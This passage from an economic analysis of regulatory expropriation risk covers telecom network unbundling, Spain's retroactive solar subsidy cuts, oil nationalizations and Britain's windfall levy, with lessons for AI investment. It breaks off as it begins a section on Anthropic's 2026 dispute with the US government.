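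The method is total element long-run incremental cost, or TELRIC. The commission works out what it would cost to supply that part of the network with the most efficient technology now available and the cheapest layout, taking only the locations of the incumbent's switching centers as given. It then adds a reasonable share of common costs. It does not consider what the incumbent paid for the equipment.

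Entrants soon found they could rent every part at once. This package, known as the platform, let a company with no wires or switches sell telephone service under its own name. In *Mandatory Unbundling and Irreversible Investment in Telecom Networks*, a paper that the incumbent Verizon commissioned, Pindyck (2004) put the platform's typical discount from the retail price at more than 45%, compared with 15% to 25% for ordinary resale. By mid-2002 the platform supplied 35% of entrants' lines, up from 6% at the end of 1999.

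### Why the formula may not repay the owner

Equipment often gets cheaper, and a rent based on its current cost then doesn't cover what the owner paid. Pindyck gives the example of an incumbent that bought a switch for $1 million two years ago. The switch now costs $800,000, so the commission bases the rent on that price and the owner never recovers the other $200,000. An incumbent that expects this will not buy the switch.

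That conclusion depends on how the commission treats depreciation. Suppose the switch's whole $200,000 fall in value happens in the first year, investors require 10%, and there is no wear. A first-year rent of $300,000 covers the $100,000 return and the lost value, while a rent of $100,000 leaves the owner $200,000 short. The FCC let state commissions allow faster depreciation and a higher cost of capital than the old utility rules, if the incumbent could show that it needed them. Loops, which made up about half of the plant, also used copper and fiber technology that had changed little in decades. So TELRIC could repay the owner, provided the commission forecast the fall in prices and included it in the rent from the start. For short-lived AI chips, an error in that forecast would cost the owner far more than it did for copper wire.

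The entrants' freedom to choose is harder to correct for. They can rent in small quantities without a long-term contract. Suppose that laying fiber to a home costs $1,000 and brings in income worth $1,500 today if demand is strong or $500 if it is weak. If the two are equally likely, the owner breaks even on average. If rivals can rent the fiber at a price worth $1,000, they will do so when demand is strong and compete until the owner's income falls to $1,000. When demand is weak, they will stay away and the owner will get $500. The owner's average income is then $750, which is less than the fiber costs, so nobody lays it.

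The Supreme Court warned of this lopsided outcome in *Duquesne*, but here rivals cause it by choosing when to rent, even if the regulator never changes its method. The example exaggerates the loss because it assumes that rivals compete away every dollar above cost. In mid-2001 the incumbents still had 91% of local lines.

Pindyck points out that a telephone company can resell a switch but may not recover what it paid, because it will usually want to sell when demand for telephone service is weak and other companies are trying to sell switches too. Similarly, a data center owner could probably sell its chips elsewhere at a fair price after a dispute with one government, but not during a general AI slump.

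### The takings claim in *Verizon*

Incumbents argued that rents so far removed from what they had spent would amount to taking their property. J. Gregory Sidak and Daniel Spulber had set out the theory in 1996 under the name "deregulatory takings". They argued that regulators had in effect made a contract with the monopolies and broke it by opening the market. Baumol and Merrill noted in the *New York University Law Review* that the idea moved quickly from academic journals to tribunals and courtrooms, where incumbents used it to contest the rents.

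The incumbents' takings claim failed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. FCC* (2002). They had compared an estimated $180 billion for an efficient new national network with $342 billion of plant on their books. Justice Souter, writing for the majority, pointed out that the larger figure ignored depreciation, and that the net value was $166 billion, less than their own estimate for the new network. The incumbents had also presented no actual rates for the justices to examine, and since *Hope* the Court has judged the rates themselves rather than the method used to set them. They could not complain of an opportunistic switch of methods either, because no wholesale market in network parts had existed before 1996, and Souter wrote that investors could not "rely indefinitely on traditional ratemaking methods".

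The justices also disagreed about whether the rules discouraged investment. Entrants reported spending $55 billion on new facilities between 1996 and 2000, and the incumbents spent over $100 billion in roughly the same years. Given this spending, the majority thought it hard to call the scheme an unreasonable way to promote investment. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, replied that the spending had probably happened despite the rules, because an incumbent would have to share the benefits of a successful innovation with its competitors and bear the cost of most failures alone. Neither side could show what companies would have spent under other rules, and the spending coincided with the telecoms boom.

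### Share prices and the cost of equity

*Mandatory Unbundling, UNE-P, and the Cost of Equity* (Ingraham and Sidak, 2003) tested for the effect using stock market data. Sidak had argued in 2000, with Thomas Jorde and David Teece, that entrants rent the incumbent's lines in a slump, when prices are too low to justify building, and build their own in a boom. The incumbent's profits then suffer most in slumps, which should raise its beta and the return its shareholders demand.

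The test compared the daily returns of three incumbents with those of the S&P 500 for the 22 months before and the 22 months after March 2001, when a US recession began.

| Company | Beta before March 2001 | Beta afterwards | Published rise in cost of equity | Rise with a 5-point market premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BellSouth | 0.45 | 0.91 | 4.1 points | 2.3 points |
| Verizon | 0.62 | 0.88 | 2.4 points | 1.3 points |
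| SBC | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |

The published figures are too high because Ingraham and Sidak multiplied the rise in beta by the market's full return of 8.9% a year, while the standard formula uses only the return above the risk-free rate. The last column uses an assumed excess return of 5 percentage points. The rise in SBC's beta was not statistically significant.

The incumbents' betas had stayed flat in the recession of 1990–91, before unbundling, which supports the theory. The timing of the rise within the later recession is weaker evidence. Robert Ekelund and George Ford had run a similar test on weekly returns up to June 2002 and found that the betas fell. When Ingraham and Sidak repeated it with daily returns over the same period, BellSouth's beta rose by only 0.19 against the S&P 500, and none of the three changes was statistically significant. Adding the rest of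 2002 took BellSouth's rise to 0.44, so most of it came from about six months. Unbundling may still be the cause, because the Supreme Court had just upheld TELRIC and entrants were renting the platform in growing numbers. But WorldCom, one of the largest telecoms companies, also went bankrupt in July 2002 after an accounting fraud, which shook investors in the whole industry.

Ingraham and Sidak also studied how the incumbents' shares responded to news on two days. On January 6, 2003, the Wall Street Journal reported that the FCC would in effect end the platform. The shares of the four largest incumbents rose 8.4%, or $18.8 billion. The general rise in the market explained less than a third of that gain. On February 20, the FCC largely left the platform's future to the states, and the incumbents' shares fell 5.7 percentage points more than expected from the market's movement.

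Shares in incumbents would rise on the January news even if investors only expected weaker competition. To tell the explanations apart, Ingraham and Sidak looked at four network equipment makers, which gain only if somebody builds. Their shares beat the market by about 5% on the January date and trailed it by about 3% on the February one. Both moves fit the theory, but only one of the four estimates passed even a loose test of significance. A rise in share prices also can't show that the cost of equity changed, since higher expected profits would raise them too. The article names no funder, though Sidak was testing a hypothesis he had helped to propose.

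### Regulators asked for more after incumbents invested

*Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012) measures investment directly, as the yearly change in each company's land, buildings and equipment, for more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 EU countries from 1997 to 2006. It measures regulation with an index from 0 to 1 based on five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the incumbent had to lease its whole loop and whether it had to let rivals sell broadband over lines it had upgraded.

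Regulation affects investment, but investment may also affect regulation, so a simple comparison can mislead. Grajek and Röller therefore used influences on regulation that should not affect telecoms investment directly: the governing parties' positions on regulation and European integration, and the rules in comparable EU countries. Without this step they found no significant effect of regulation on investment. With it, a rise of 0.5 in the index, about the increase in western European countries between 1997 and 2002, cut the incumbent's infrastructure by 49% at first. Entrants' combined infrastructure rose by 60%, although individual entrants tended to invest less. Once the two groups had fully reacted to each other, incumbents had lost 47% and entrants had gained 96%. Grajek and Röller put the net loss for the EU at €16.4 billion, almost 23% of the infrastructure.

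That total is fragile. The model works in logarithms, so a change of −0.47 means multiplying by e^(−0.47), or about 0.63, which is a fall of 37% rather than 47%. The same conversion raises the entrants' gain from 96% to about 160%. With the average sizes in the sample (€2.35 billion for an incumbent and €463 million for all of a country's entrants together), the net loss shrinks to roughly €3 billion. The estimate for entrants is also statistically weak. After the correction, there is still evidence of harm to incumbents, but not of a large fall in total investment.

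The most important finding for expropriation risk is that regulators opened an incumbent's network further to rivals when its infrastructure grew. A doubling of the infrastructure raised the index by about 0.11 within the year and 0.16 in the long run, which is four-fifths of one additional sharing requirement. Investment by entrants had no such effect. Grajek and Röller compared each country with itself over time, so the result does not simply reflect stricter rules in countries with big incumbents.

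In the nuclear cases, Lyon and Mayo had to infer the regulators' motives from how neighboring utilities behaved. In European telecoms, hold-up can be observed directly, because the state's demands rise after companies have invested. Something similar may have happened in the United States, where, according to a 2005 study by Robert Crandall that Grajek and Röller cite, higher spending by incumbents in 1996–99 was associated with lower regulated rents in 2002.

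The regulators need not have meant any harm. Sharing a line is worth much more if the line can carry broadband than if it carries only calls, so an official who cared only about consumers would also ask for more sharing once the upgrade was finished. Kydland and Prescott's well-meaning government does the same. A better reason for caution is that the method had the most trouble isolating changes in the incumbent's infrastructure, the variable this finding depends on. The simple regression gives an effect about a fifth as large, though still statistically significant.

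Deutsche Telekom, the German incumbent, had an interest in the paper's findings. It initiated and supported the paper, according to Grajek and Röller's 2011 seminar slides, and the published article acknowledges its financial support.

### Cheaper calls and duplicate wires

Grajek and Röller did not study prices, and they warn that their results can't show whether access rules benefited the public overall. Defenders of sharing argue that it brings in competitors who could never afford to lay their own lines. *Structural Simulation of Facility Sharing* (2005), from the consultancy Brattle Group, accepts that sharing may have brought in competitors and lowered retail prices in the short run, but concludes that it reduced total investment in local networks.

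Some lost investment does not harm society. Breyer, although he criticized TELRIC, compared parts of the network to a railroad bridge over the Mississippi. He argued that a regulator who wants competing trains should make the owner share the bridge, because a second one would be a waste. A fall in spending on duplicate wires is therefore a benefit, unlike an incumbent's delay in upgrading the only wires available.

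Sharing may also encourage building. An entrant can rent lines while it learns the market and gains customers, then lay its own, a sequence economists call the ladder of investment. An incumbent may upgrade early so that an entrant does not get there first. Among the studies that Grajek and Röller review, one covering the United States and Europe concluded that low access prices spur investment, and two others found that opening markets to entry raised total telecoms investment. The latter two combined fixed lines with mobile networks, where several companies can profitably build side by side, so they are limited evidence about the loop. *What Did the Unbundled Network Element Platform Cost?*, an American law article, describes the debate over investment under the platform as "largely inconclusive".

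### Exempting new lines

A regulator who wants both cheap access to old wires and investment in new ones can promise not to force companies to share the new ones. The FCC did this in February 2003, in the same decision that preserved most of the platform. Incumbents did not have to lease fiber that ran all the way to newly built homes, and where fiber replaced copper, they had to lease only a channel good enough for voice calls. Their shares still fell that day, which suggests that investors cared more about the rent on existing lines than about the freedom to profit from future ones. In December 2004 the FCC decided to end forced leasing of the platform as well, after a one-year transition. Verizon began laying fiber to homes in 2004. The exemption may have encouraged it, but so did competition from cable companies, which were already selling fast internet access.

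Germany tried to go further by writing the promise into law. In 2005 Deutsche Telekom announced plans to spend up to €3 billion on faster lines in 50 cities and asked not to be forced to share them. Parliament agreed, and from February 2007 the telecoms regulator had to leave "new markets" alone unless doing so would obstruct competition in the long run. In deciding whether to step in, it had to give special weight to investment.

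The European Commission sued, and in December 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled against the German law in *Commission v Germany*. EU directives required the national regulator to weigh competition, consumers' interests and investment case by case, so parliament could not settle the balance in advance. Deutsche Telekom had built much of the network by then. An investor could conclude either that the promise had been unnecessary or that it lasted only until the money was spent.

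### Who can restrain the regulator

The German exemption failed because the body that made the law lacked the authority to do so, and better wording would not have saved it. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) makes a more general version of this point by comparing telecoms in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. It finds that many different regulatory procedures can produce satisfactory results, as long as something restrains officials from acting arbitrarily. Courts can provide this restraint, as can a legislature that the executive does not control. According to *The Institutions of Regulation*, a later study that builds on this work, rules on prices and entry show their effects only once such restraints are in place.

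Countries without strong restraints on government can sometimes protect investors through a company's license. In 1988, Jamaica gave its telephone company a license that promised a return within a fixed range. The company could enforce the license as a contract in court, with a final appeal to the Privy Council in London. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994) found in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* that investment in Britain had jumped although the constitution gave companies no protection against official discretion. The license is again part of the explanation, because the regulator could not change it against the company's wishes without first persuading a separate competition authority.

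By this reasoning, a company building a data center has less to fear from a strict statute than from an official who can change the company's terms without legislation. Strong courts protect investors from arbitrary officials but not from a lawful change of policy. American telephone companies had strong courts and an independent legislature, and they still had to rent out their networks. Congress had ordered the sharing, and the FCC had followed the proper procedure in pricing it.

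## Energy: Spain's solar cuts and the taking of oil profits

When regulators opened the telephone networks, much of what the owners lost went to their rivals. In energy, it has usually gone to customers or the treasury. Spain cut the payments it had guaranteed to solar and wind farms because the payments had become too expensive, while oil-producing countries have seized fields and raised taxes mostly when prices were high and there was more to take.

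### A guaranteed price without a limit on quantity

From the 1990s on, Spanish governments of both main parties subsidized renewable power to reduce fuel imports and emissions and to create jobs. *The politics of renewable power in Spain* (Duffield, 2020) describes how they kept adjusting the terms to make investors feel safer. In 2004 the government guaranteed support for each plant's whole life. In 2007, Royal Decree 661/2007 let owners choose between a fixed price per unit of electricity, which rose every year with consumer prices, and a premium on top of the market price. Photovoltaic plants, which use ordinary solar panels, could get only the fixed price, but the government raised it by 82% for those between 100 kilowatts and 10 megawatts. Owners of solar thermal plants, which use mirrors to raise steam, could expect to earn up to 8% a year at the fixed price, or 7% to 11% with the premium,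 according to *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/1235* (European Commission, 2025).

The Spanish government wanted 400 megawatts of photovoltaic capacity by 2010. Under the decree, developers could keep registering plants for at least a year after capacity came close to the target, so reaching the target set off a rush. Capacity grew from 146 megawatts at the end of 2006 to 3,398 at the end of 2008. Payments to renewable generators rose from less than €1 billion a year in the mid-2000s to more than €5 billion after 2010, and about half of that went to photovoltaic plants.

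Electricity customers were supposed to cover the power system's costs through charges that the government set. But since 1997 the government had held prices down to protect customers, so the system spent more than it collected. This shortfall, known as the tariff deficit, grew by about €5 billion a year between 2008 and 2011 and reached some €30 billion, or 3% of Spain's GDP. Duffield points out that renewables were only one cause. The annual deficit was already high before they expanded rapidly, and studies found that wind lowered the market price of electricity by more than its support cost, although solar did not. By the late 2000s, however, payments to renewables were the largest of the system's regulated costs, and Spain was in a deep recession.

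The owner of a solar panel, like the owner of a finished reactor, will keep selling power even at a very low price, so Spain could cut payments to existing plants without losing their electricity.

### How Spain cut the payments

Closing the scheme to newcomers, which the government did in January 2012, broke no promise to anyone who had already built. These changes affected plants that were already running:

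| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2010 | A limit on the hours per year for which photovoltaic plants could collect the guaranteed price |
| December 2012 | No more support for electricity that solar thermal plants made by burning gas |
| February 2013 | Guaranteed prices tied to an index lower than consumer prices |
| July 2013 | Abolition of the guaranteed prices |
| June 2014 | Detailed rules for the replacement, a return of 7.398% a year on the cost of a "standard" plant |

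The government calculated the 7.398% rate by adding three percentage points to the average yield on its ten-year bonds. The new formula applied this rate, which looks close to what owners had expected, to a plant's whole life, including past years. A plant that had earned more than 7.4% in its early years would therefore receive less from then on.

Ignoring taxes, a €100 million plant on course to earn 11% a year over 25 years, the top of the range for solar thermal, would collect about €11.9 million a year after running costs. A return of 7.4% from the start would have required only €8.9 million. If the rules changed after five years and the state counted the plant's earlier earnings toward a 7.4% return over all 25 years, the plant would collect €7.2 million a year for the remaining twenty, a cut of 39%.

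Chile had done a similar calculation four decades earlier. In a 1972 speech to the United Nations, quoted in Engel and Fischer's *Optimal Resource Extraction Contracts under Threat of Expropriation*, President Allende said that Chile had deducted from the copper companies' compensation the profits above 12% a year that they had earned since 1956. Spain did not ask anyone for money back, but it too judged past profits by a limit that nobody had announced when the owners earned them.

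Under the standard that the US Supreme Court set in *Hope*, Spain would probably have taken nothing, since 7.4% is a normal return on the money invested. Silván and Manzanedo (2025) report in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* that investors who challenged the reforms of 2010 to 2014 in Spanish courts lost in virtually all cases. The government could also argue that panels had become much cheaper and that some producers had received far more than they needed to build. But the owners had invested on the promise of a price that gave them the chance to earn more than 7.4% if they built cheaply and ran their plants well. Spain replaced this price with a regulated return after it knew which plants had done well, the kind of switch that the US Supreme Court had warned against in *Duquesne*.

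### What lenders asked for afterwards

As part of the EU research project DiaCore, Noothout, de Jager and colleagues estimated what it cost to finance an onshore wind farm in each EU country in 2014 (*The impact of risks in renewable energy investments*, 2016). They built a model from share prices and borrowing costs, then asked more than 80 finance specialists in 26 countries to correct its results.

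| 2014, onshore wind | Germany | Spain, model | Spain, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of debt | 1.8–3.2% | 7.9–8.7% | 9–10% |
| Cost of equity | about 6% | 13% | 13–15% |
| Cost of capital | 3.5–4.5% | 8.1% | about 10% |

These differences matter a lot for a wind farm, since nearly all its costs come before it sells any power. At 4%, a turbine that costs €1 million and lasts 20 years must bring in about €74,000 a year after running costs. It must bring in €103,000 at 8.1%, which is 39% more, and €117,000 at 10%. Noothout and colleagues observe that a mediocre site in Germany could therefore be a better investment than a windy one in Spain.

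Only four people were interviewed about Spain. They ranked the design of its policy as the greatest risk and sudden policy change second, but disagreed about whether the model's estimate was right or too low. They also said that nobody was financing new projects in Spain at the time, so their figures describe hypothetical loans.

Much of the gap with Germany also had nothing to do with the solar cuts. In 2014 Spain's government paid about 1.5 percentage points more than Germany's to borrow for ten years. German banks were also competing fiercely to lend to wind farms, while the crisis had weakened Spanish banks. Subtracting the 1.5 points from the modelled gap of about 4 leaves roughly 2.6 for everything else. If a new cut took 30% of an asset's remaining value, fear of cuts alone would explain those 2.6 points only if investors expected a cut about every twelve years. That forecast was not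 unreasonable after four years of repeated rule changes, but attributing all 2.6 points to broken promises gives only an upper limit on their effect.

Romania allows a cleaner comparison over time, though the evidence comes from only two interviews. At the end of 2013, the government cut support for wind from six tradable green certificates to four. In 2014 the cost of equity was 16–18%, considerably higher than before, and banks were considerably more cautious. One interviewee said banks now wanted owners to put up at least 75% of the money.

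### Whether investors stayed away

Sendstad and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of subsidy retraction on European renewable energy investments*, measured the effect on investment using EU data from 2000 to 2017. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in investment in countries that cut support retroactively with the change over the same years in countries that did not. A retroactive cut reduced the investment rate by about 45% for photovoltaics and 16% for onshore wind. They conclude that the resulting mistrust is likely to last.

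The comparison works only if both groups of countries would otherwise have followed similar paths. Spain shows why this is hard to establish. Its photovoltaic capacity did not grow in 2009, a year before the first retroactive cut, because the government had already lowered the price for new plants and limited their number. Wind developers kept building after 2010, adding about 1,360 megawatts in 2011 and 1,570 in 2012, but only 20 in 2014. By then new projects received no subsidy, which would have stopped most of them even if investors had trusted the government completely. The comparison can allow for some of this, but if governments tended to break their promises in a slump or after a boom, it will overstate how much of the decline the broken promises caused.

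Economic models predict different reactions depending on what investors expect to lose. In *Green capacity investment under subsidy withdrawal risk*, a higher chance that a subsidy will disappear makes a company invest sooner but on a smaller scale, since it might get no subsidy if it waits. In a model by Hagspiel and colleagues, where the state may also lower the price for plants already running, a higher chance of a change makes investors less likely to build. They prefer a lower price that they expect to last. Spain saw both reactions. Investors rushed to qualify in 2008 before the terms got worse, then stopped building after the government had shown that qualifying gave little protection.

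The standstill ended within a few years. Spain began auctioning the right to build new capacity in 2016, and thousands of megawatts started up in 2019, with more to follow. Duffield explains that wind and solar had become cheap enough to compete without government subsidies, and that a growing number of companies built plants without them. Investors who could earn enough by selling electricity on the market relied much less on the government's promises.

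### Awards that Spain has not paid

Foreign owners had a remedy that Spanish owners lacked. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 obliges member states to treat each other's energy investors fairly and lets investors take disputes to arbitrators instead of national courts. In 2018 arbitrators awarded Antin, an infrastructure investor with holdings in solar thermal plants, compensation that they later set at €101 million. NextEra, an American utility group whose two solar thermal plants struggled after the cuts, won more than €290 million, as PV Tech reported in *Spain ordered to pay €290m-plus over subsidy u-turn*. The tribunal decided that Spain had denied NextEra "fair and equitable treatment" and failed to protect its legitimate expectations. An investor can prove this without having lost the asset, so the treaty offers broader protection than American takings law.

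Collecting the money has been much harder. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 and 2021 that investors from one EU country cannot take another EU country to arbitration of this kind, and in 2022 that courts in the EU must not enforce the resulting awards. In March 2025 the European Commission decided that paying Antin would be illegal state aid. It also noted that Spain had never sought the approval that EU law required for the 2007 scheme. Like Germany's government when it exempted new telephone lines, Spain's government lacked the authority to make its promise to solar investors on its own.

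Judges outside the EU have been more helpful to investors. Australia's Federal Court ordered Spain to pay over €469 million on four awards, including NextEra's (Chambers, *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*, 2025). In May 2026, a judge in Washington refused to pause collection of an award that had grown to more than $47 million, citing the creditor's "long and difficult trail" (Simson, *Spain Can't Delay $47M Award Collection, D.C. Judge Says*, 2026). Delay can also increase what Spain owes. After a committee annulled an award of €128 million because one arbitrator appeared biased, a new tribunal awarded the same investors more than twice as much (Mealey's, *Split Tribunal Says Spain Owes Investors 262M Euros After Resubmission*, 2025).

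In June 2025 Spain paid €32 million, its first payment of a judgment enforcing one of these awards, according to Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that acted for the creditor. The Japanese company JGC had won the award in 2021, but an American fund owned the rights by the time Spain paid, and the payment came from money deposited in Belgium after a seizure there. In May 2026 Spain still owed more than €2.3 billion in awards, interest and costs, according to Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026), and creditors were trying to intercept the fees that airlines pay to cross Spanish airspace. If nobody else has collected, investors have received about 1.4% of what arbitrators said they were owed.

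In 2019 Spain also offered to keep the 7.398% return until 2031 for owners who gave up their claims, which was generous when its ten-year bonds paid less than 1%. A treaty therefore has some value even if the state refuses to pay, but an investor who assumes full compensation when calculating the loss from a taking will greatly underestimate the risk.

### Why oil states seize when prices are high

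Spain took from its solar owners during a slump, whereas governments tend to seize oil fields during booms. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) studied nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006. An earlier version, summarized in their VoxEU column *High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism*, counted 73 nationalizations up to 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when oil was expensive. They almost stopped when the price fell in the 1980s and 1990s, then returned after 2000 as it rose.

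Guriev and colleagues found that nationalizations were more likely when oil was expensive compared with its long-run trend, and when the country had few checks on its government. Both results hold when they compare each country only with itself at other times, so the results don't merely reflect some countries always being prone to nationalizing. Mahdavi (2014) found the same pattern in separate data on when governments founded national oil companies.

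When oil is expensive, a government could tax the company more heavily and leave an efficient operator in place, so it isn't obvious why it would seize the field instead. Guriev and colleagues argue that such a deal needs somebody to enforce it, but the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer.

In Thomas and Worrall's model, profits are most at risk when they are high but not expected to last. The host government keeps its agreement as long as d + V ≥ f(I), where d is its agreed share of the year's output, V is the present value of the future payments it would lose by seizing that output, and f(I) is the value of the output. If a field produces $100 million of oil a year, d is $60 million and V is $50 million, keeping the agreement is worth $110 million, so the government leaves the company alone. If the oil price then doubles for one year, the output is worth $200 million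 and the government's share is $120 million, but V stays at $50 million because the price will soon fall again. Keeping the agreement is now worth only $170 million, so the government seizes the oil. If the price had doubled permanently, V would have doubled too, and the government would keep the agreement because it would be worth $220 million.

The effect of weak checks on the executive is less certain than that of prices. Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, repeated the analysis using only countries that produced oil or gas. A price one standard deviation higher raised the yearly probability of expropriation by 0.84 percentage points, which is large compared with the 0.25% a year that Kobrin's count implies. The measure of checks on the executive was no longer statistically significant after controlling for national income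 and production. A broader score of investment risk remained significant, but that score includes the risk of expropriation, so the finding is partly circular.

### How contracts price the threat

Stroebel and van Benthem's main contribution concerns the contracts themselves. They had tax terms for 2,468 agreements on oil and gas fields in 38 countries and used a simulator to calculate how much each government would receive at different oil prices. The payment per barrel, y, turned out to be close to a straight line:

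y(p) = α + γ(p − p̄),

where p is the oil price, p̄ its average and α the payment at the average price. The slope γ is the government's share of each additional dollar.

A government that relies on oil money prefers a low γ, so that the company absorbs the swings in price. Suppose the average price is $60 and α is $40. With γ at zero, the government gets $40 a barrel whatever the price. With γ at 0.75, it gets $70 when the price rises to $100 but only $10 when it falls to $20. But under the steady payment, the company keeps $60 a barrel before costs when the price is $100, instead of $30, so the government has twice as much to gain by seizing the field. Companies should therefore offer such insurance only to governments they trust.

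The contracts fit this reasoning. Where checks on the executive were one standard deviation stronger, γ was about 0.05 lower, so the government gave up about five cents of each extra dollar in exchange for steadier income. Countries that relied more on foreign investment got more insurance. Countries that had already produced a lot of oil, and could better run the fields without foreign help, got less insurance and had more seizures.

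The effects are modest, and the measures of institutions, foreign investment and experience explain only about 5–7% of the variation in γ. Stroebel and van Benthem call the results suggestive, because something they did not measure could influence both the contracts and the institutions. Still, the threat of expropriation can change who bears the risk even if it never affects an interest rate. When oil is cheap, income falls furthest for the governments that companies distrust.

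Companies could prevent more seizures by writing contracts that give the government a much larger share when prices are very high. Few contracts do this. One explanation is that negotiators who want to close the deal avoid the subject, because a company that raises it appears to distrust its host and a government that raises it appears to be planning a seizure.

Oil companies also protect themselves by going slowly, as Thomas and Worrall predicted. In *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022) study 3,494 production sites of the seven largest Western oil companies. In countries with weak checks on the government, sites reached two-thirds of their 35-year output about two years later than elsewhere. The delay appeared only after 1968, when the threat of British, French and American military intervention faded and expropriations increased,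 and it lasted until a company had worked with a country for about 20 years. They estimate that the delay costs an average country about $120 million a year, and they suggest that these gradual arrangements partly explain why so few foreign companies were ever expropriated. If they are right, the number of seizures understates the cost of the threat.

### Venezuela and the long wait for compensation

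As oil prices climbed in the 2000s, Venezuela required foreign companies to hand control of their heavy-oil projects to its state company, PDVSA. Total, Statoil, BP and Chevron accepted smaller stakes and stayed. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused, and in June 2007 they had to abandon investments worth billions of dollars.

ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips both went to arbitration. Arbitrators awarded ExxonMobil $1.6 billion in 2014, but a review committee annulled most of that in 2017. ConocoPhillips won about $8.5 billion plus interest in 2019, and Venezuela failed to overturn the award in January 2025. Winning did not bring payment, so creditors turned to the parent company of Citgo, an American refiner that PDVSA owns. In November 2025, more than 18 years after the seizure, a federal judge in Delaware approved the parent company's sale for $5.9 billion. Claims against it came to about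 $19 billion, so many creditors could expect only part of their money.

The companies that stayed kept an income but lost control, and they had no arbitration award to pursue. Shell faced a similar choice in Russia in 2006. An environmental agency threatened the license for its Sakhalin-2 project, and Shell then sold half of its 55% stake to the state-controlled Gazprom for $7.5 billion, a price that observers considered far below market value. A government can get what it wants this way without expropriating anyone, and the sale looks voluntary in the records.

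### Britain's windfall levy

Governments with strong courts usually take oil profits through taxes. In May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, Britain introduced the Energy Profits Levy on companies producing oil and gas in the North Sea, on top of 40% in existing taxes. The headline rate doesn't reflect that companies can deduct investment from the profits the levy applies to. For the first two and a half years, they could deduct more than they spent.

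| Period | Levy | Total tax on profits | Tax saved by investing £100 | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2022 | none | 40% | £46.25 | £53.75 |
| From May 2022 | 25% | 65% | £91.25 | £8.75 |
| From January 2023 | 35% | 75% | £91.40 | £8.60 |
| From November 2024 | 38% | 78% | £84.25 | £15.75 |

A company that already pays the levy therefore bears little of the cost of a new project. Suppose a project costs £100 and returns £150 in today's money. Before the levy, the company would have kept £90 of the return and paid £53.75 of the cost, a gain of £36.25. Under the present rules it keeps £33 and pays £15.75, a gain of £17.25. The company's gain falls by more than half, but a project worth doing before the levy is still worth doing, and the company earns a higher return on the money it puts in.

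This arithmetic holds only if the company has profits to deduct from and the rules stay the same while the project earns its money back. New entrants pay no levy and so get no immediate relief. The government promised to end the levy by December 2025, but it has since postponed the date three times, to March 2030, raised the rate twice and cut the allowance for ordinary investment from 80% to 29% and then to nothing. An earlier British government did much the same between 1978 and 1982. The owner of a field with a 20-year life therefore has little reason to think the present terms will last.

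It is hard to tell how much Britain's levy on oil and gas profits has reduced investment. Producers blame it for cancelled projects. Harbour Energy, one of the largest producers, cut hundreds of British jobs and expanded abroad. The American company Apache said in 2024 that it would leave the North Sea by the end of 2029, citing the levy and the cost of new emissions rules. In October 2024 the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, lowered its forecast of capital spending in the North Sea by about a quarter after the government tightened the tax. Defenders of the levy reply that production had been falling since 1999, long before the levy, and that aging fields with high costs would have lost investment to Guyana or the Gulf of Mexico anyway. Both sides can be right, since the decline of the fields explains the trend and the repeated tax changes probably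 explain why companies with good projects elsewhere left sooner.

Electricity producers heard the same argument in 2022, when EU governments agreed to take revenue above €180 per megawatt-hour from wind farms and other generators with low running costs. Governments were allowed to set different limits, and many did. According to WindEurope's *Government market interventions hit renewables investments* (2022), this uncoordinated mix of limits was hurting investment, though WindEurope represents the companies that paid.

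In November 2025 the British government kept the levy in place and announced its successor, a 35% charge on revenue from oil sold above $90 a barrel and gas above 90 pence a therm. Producers will know in advance what the state takes when prices are high. Stroebel and van Benthem found that most oil contracts lack roughly this kind of clause.

### What fast-rising revenue invites

AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than oil companies' ever did outside a price shock, and the histories of Spanish solar and oil suggest that the danger comes at different moments. Spain's guarantee failed because its cost grew with the number of people who accepted it. Many US states exempt data center equipment from sales tax and India offers a tax holiday, and these will also cost more as more data centers qualify, without anyone voting for the increase. Such promises are easy to keep while few companies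 use them, and most at risk when a construction boom coincides with a tight budget or rising household electricity bills. A modest exemption with a cap on its total cost may be worth more to an investor than a generous one without a cap.

In the oil cases, governments took profits rather than cutting subsidies, and these cases do not imply that fast growth alone makes seizure likely. A company whose sales double every year and that spends everything on more compute has little profit to take, and a government that waits will have more to tax later. In the earlier example, this means V rises along with current income. Governments are most tempted when growth has slowed but profits are still high, or when officials believe the boom is about to end. A government may also care less about future investment if it thinks the technology is already good enough and can be run without the company that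 built it, just as oil states cared less once they had learned to operate the fields.

Data center owners may not receive the windfall. A data center leased at a fixed rent earns no more when its tenant's revenue doubles, much like a solar plant on a guaranteed price, so its owner has more to fear from a broken exemption than from a tax on excess profits. Labs and chip designers resemble the oil companies. Engel and Fischer's work suggests that investors in that position do best to agree in advance that the government will receive most of the income in the very best years. Proposals for public shares in AI profits follow similar reasoning. Such an agreement would still need someone able to hold the government to it, and Britain has changed the terms of its levy twice since 2022 with parliamentary approval.

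## Anthropic and the US government, 2026

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, fell out with the US government in 2026 over what the military could do with its product. It had much less to rely on than the owners of Spanish solar plants, who could at least point to a published decree when Spain cut their payments. In less than four months, officials threatened to force Anthropic to work for the military, ordered federal agencies to drop it, told defense contractors to stop dealing with it and restricted who could use its two newest models. Investors kept paying more for the company, and in November it completed the largest initial public offering (first sale of shares to the public) in history.

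### A contract clause and an ultimatum

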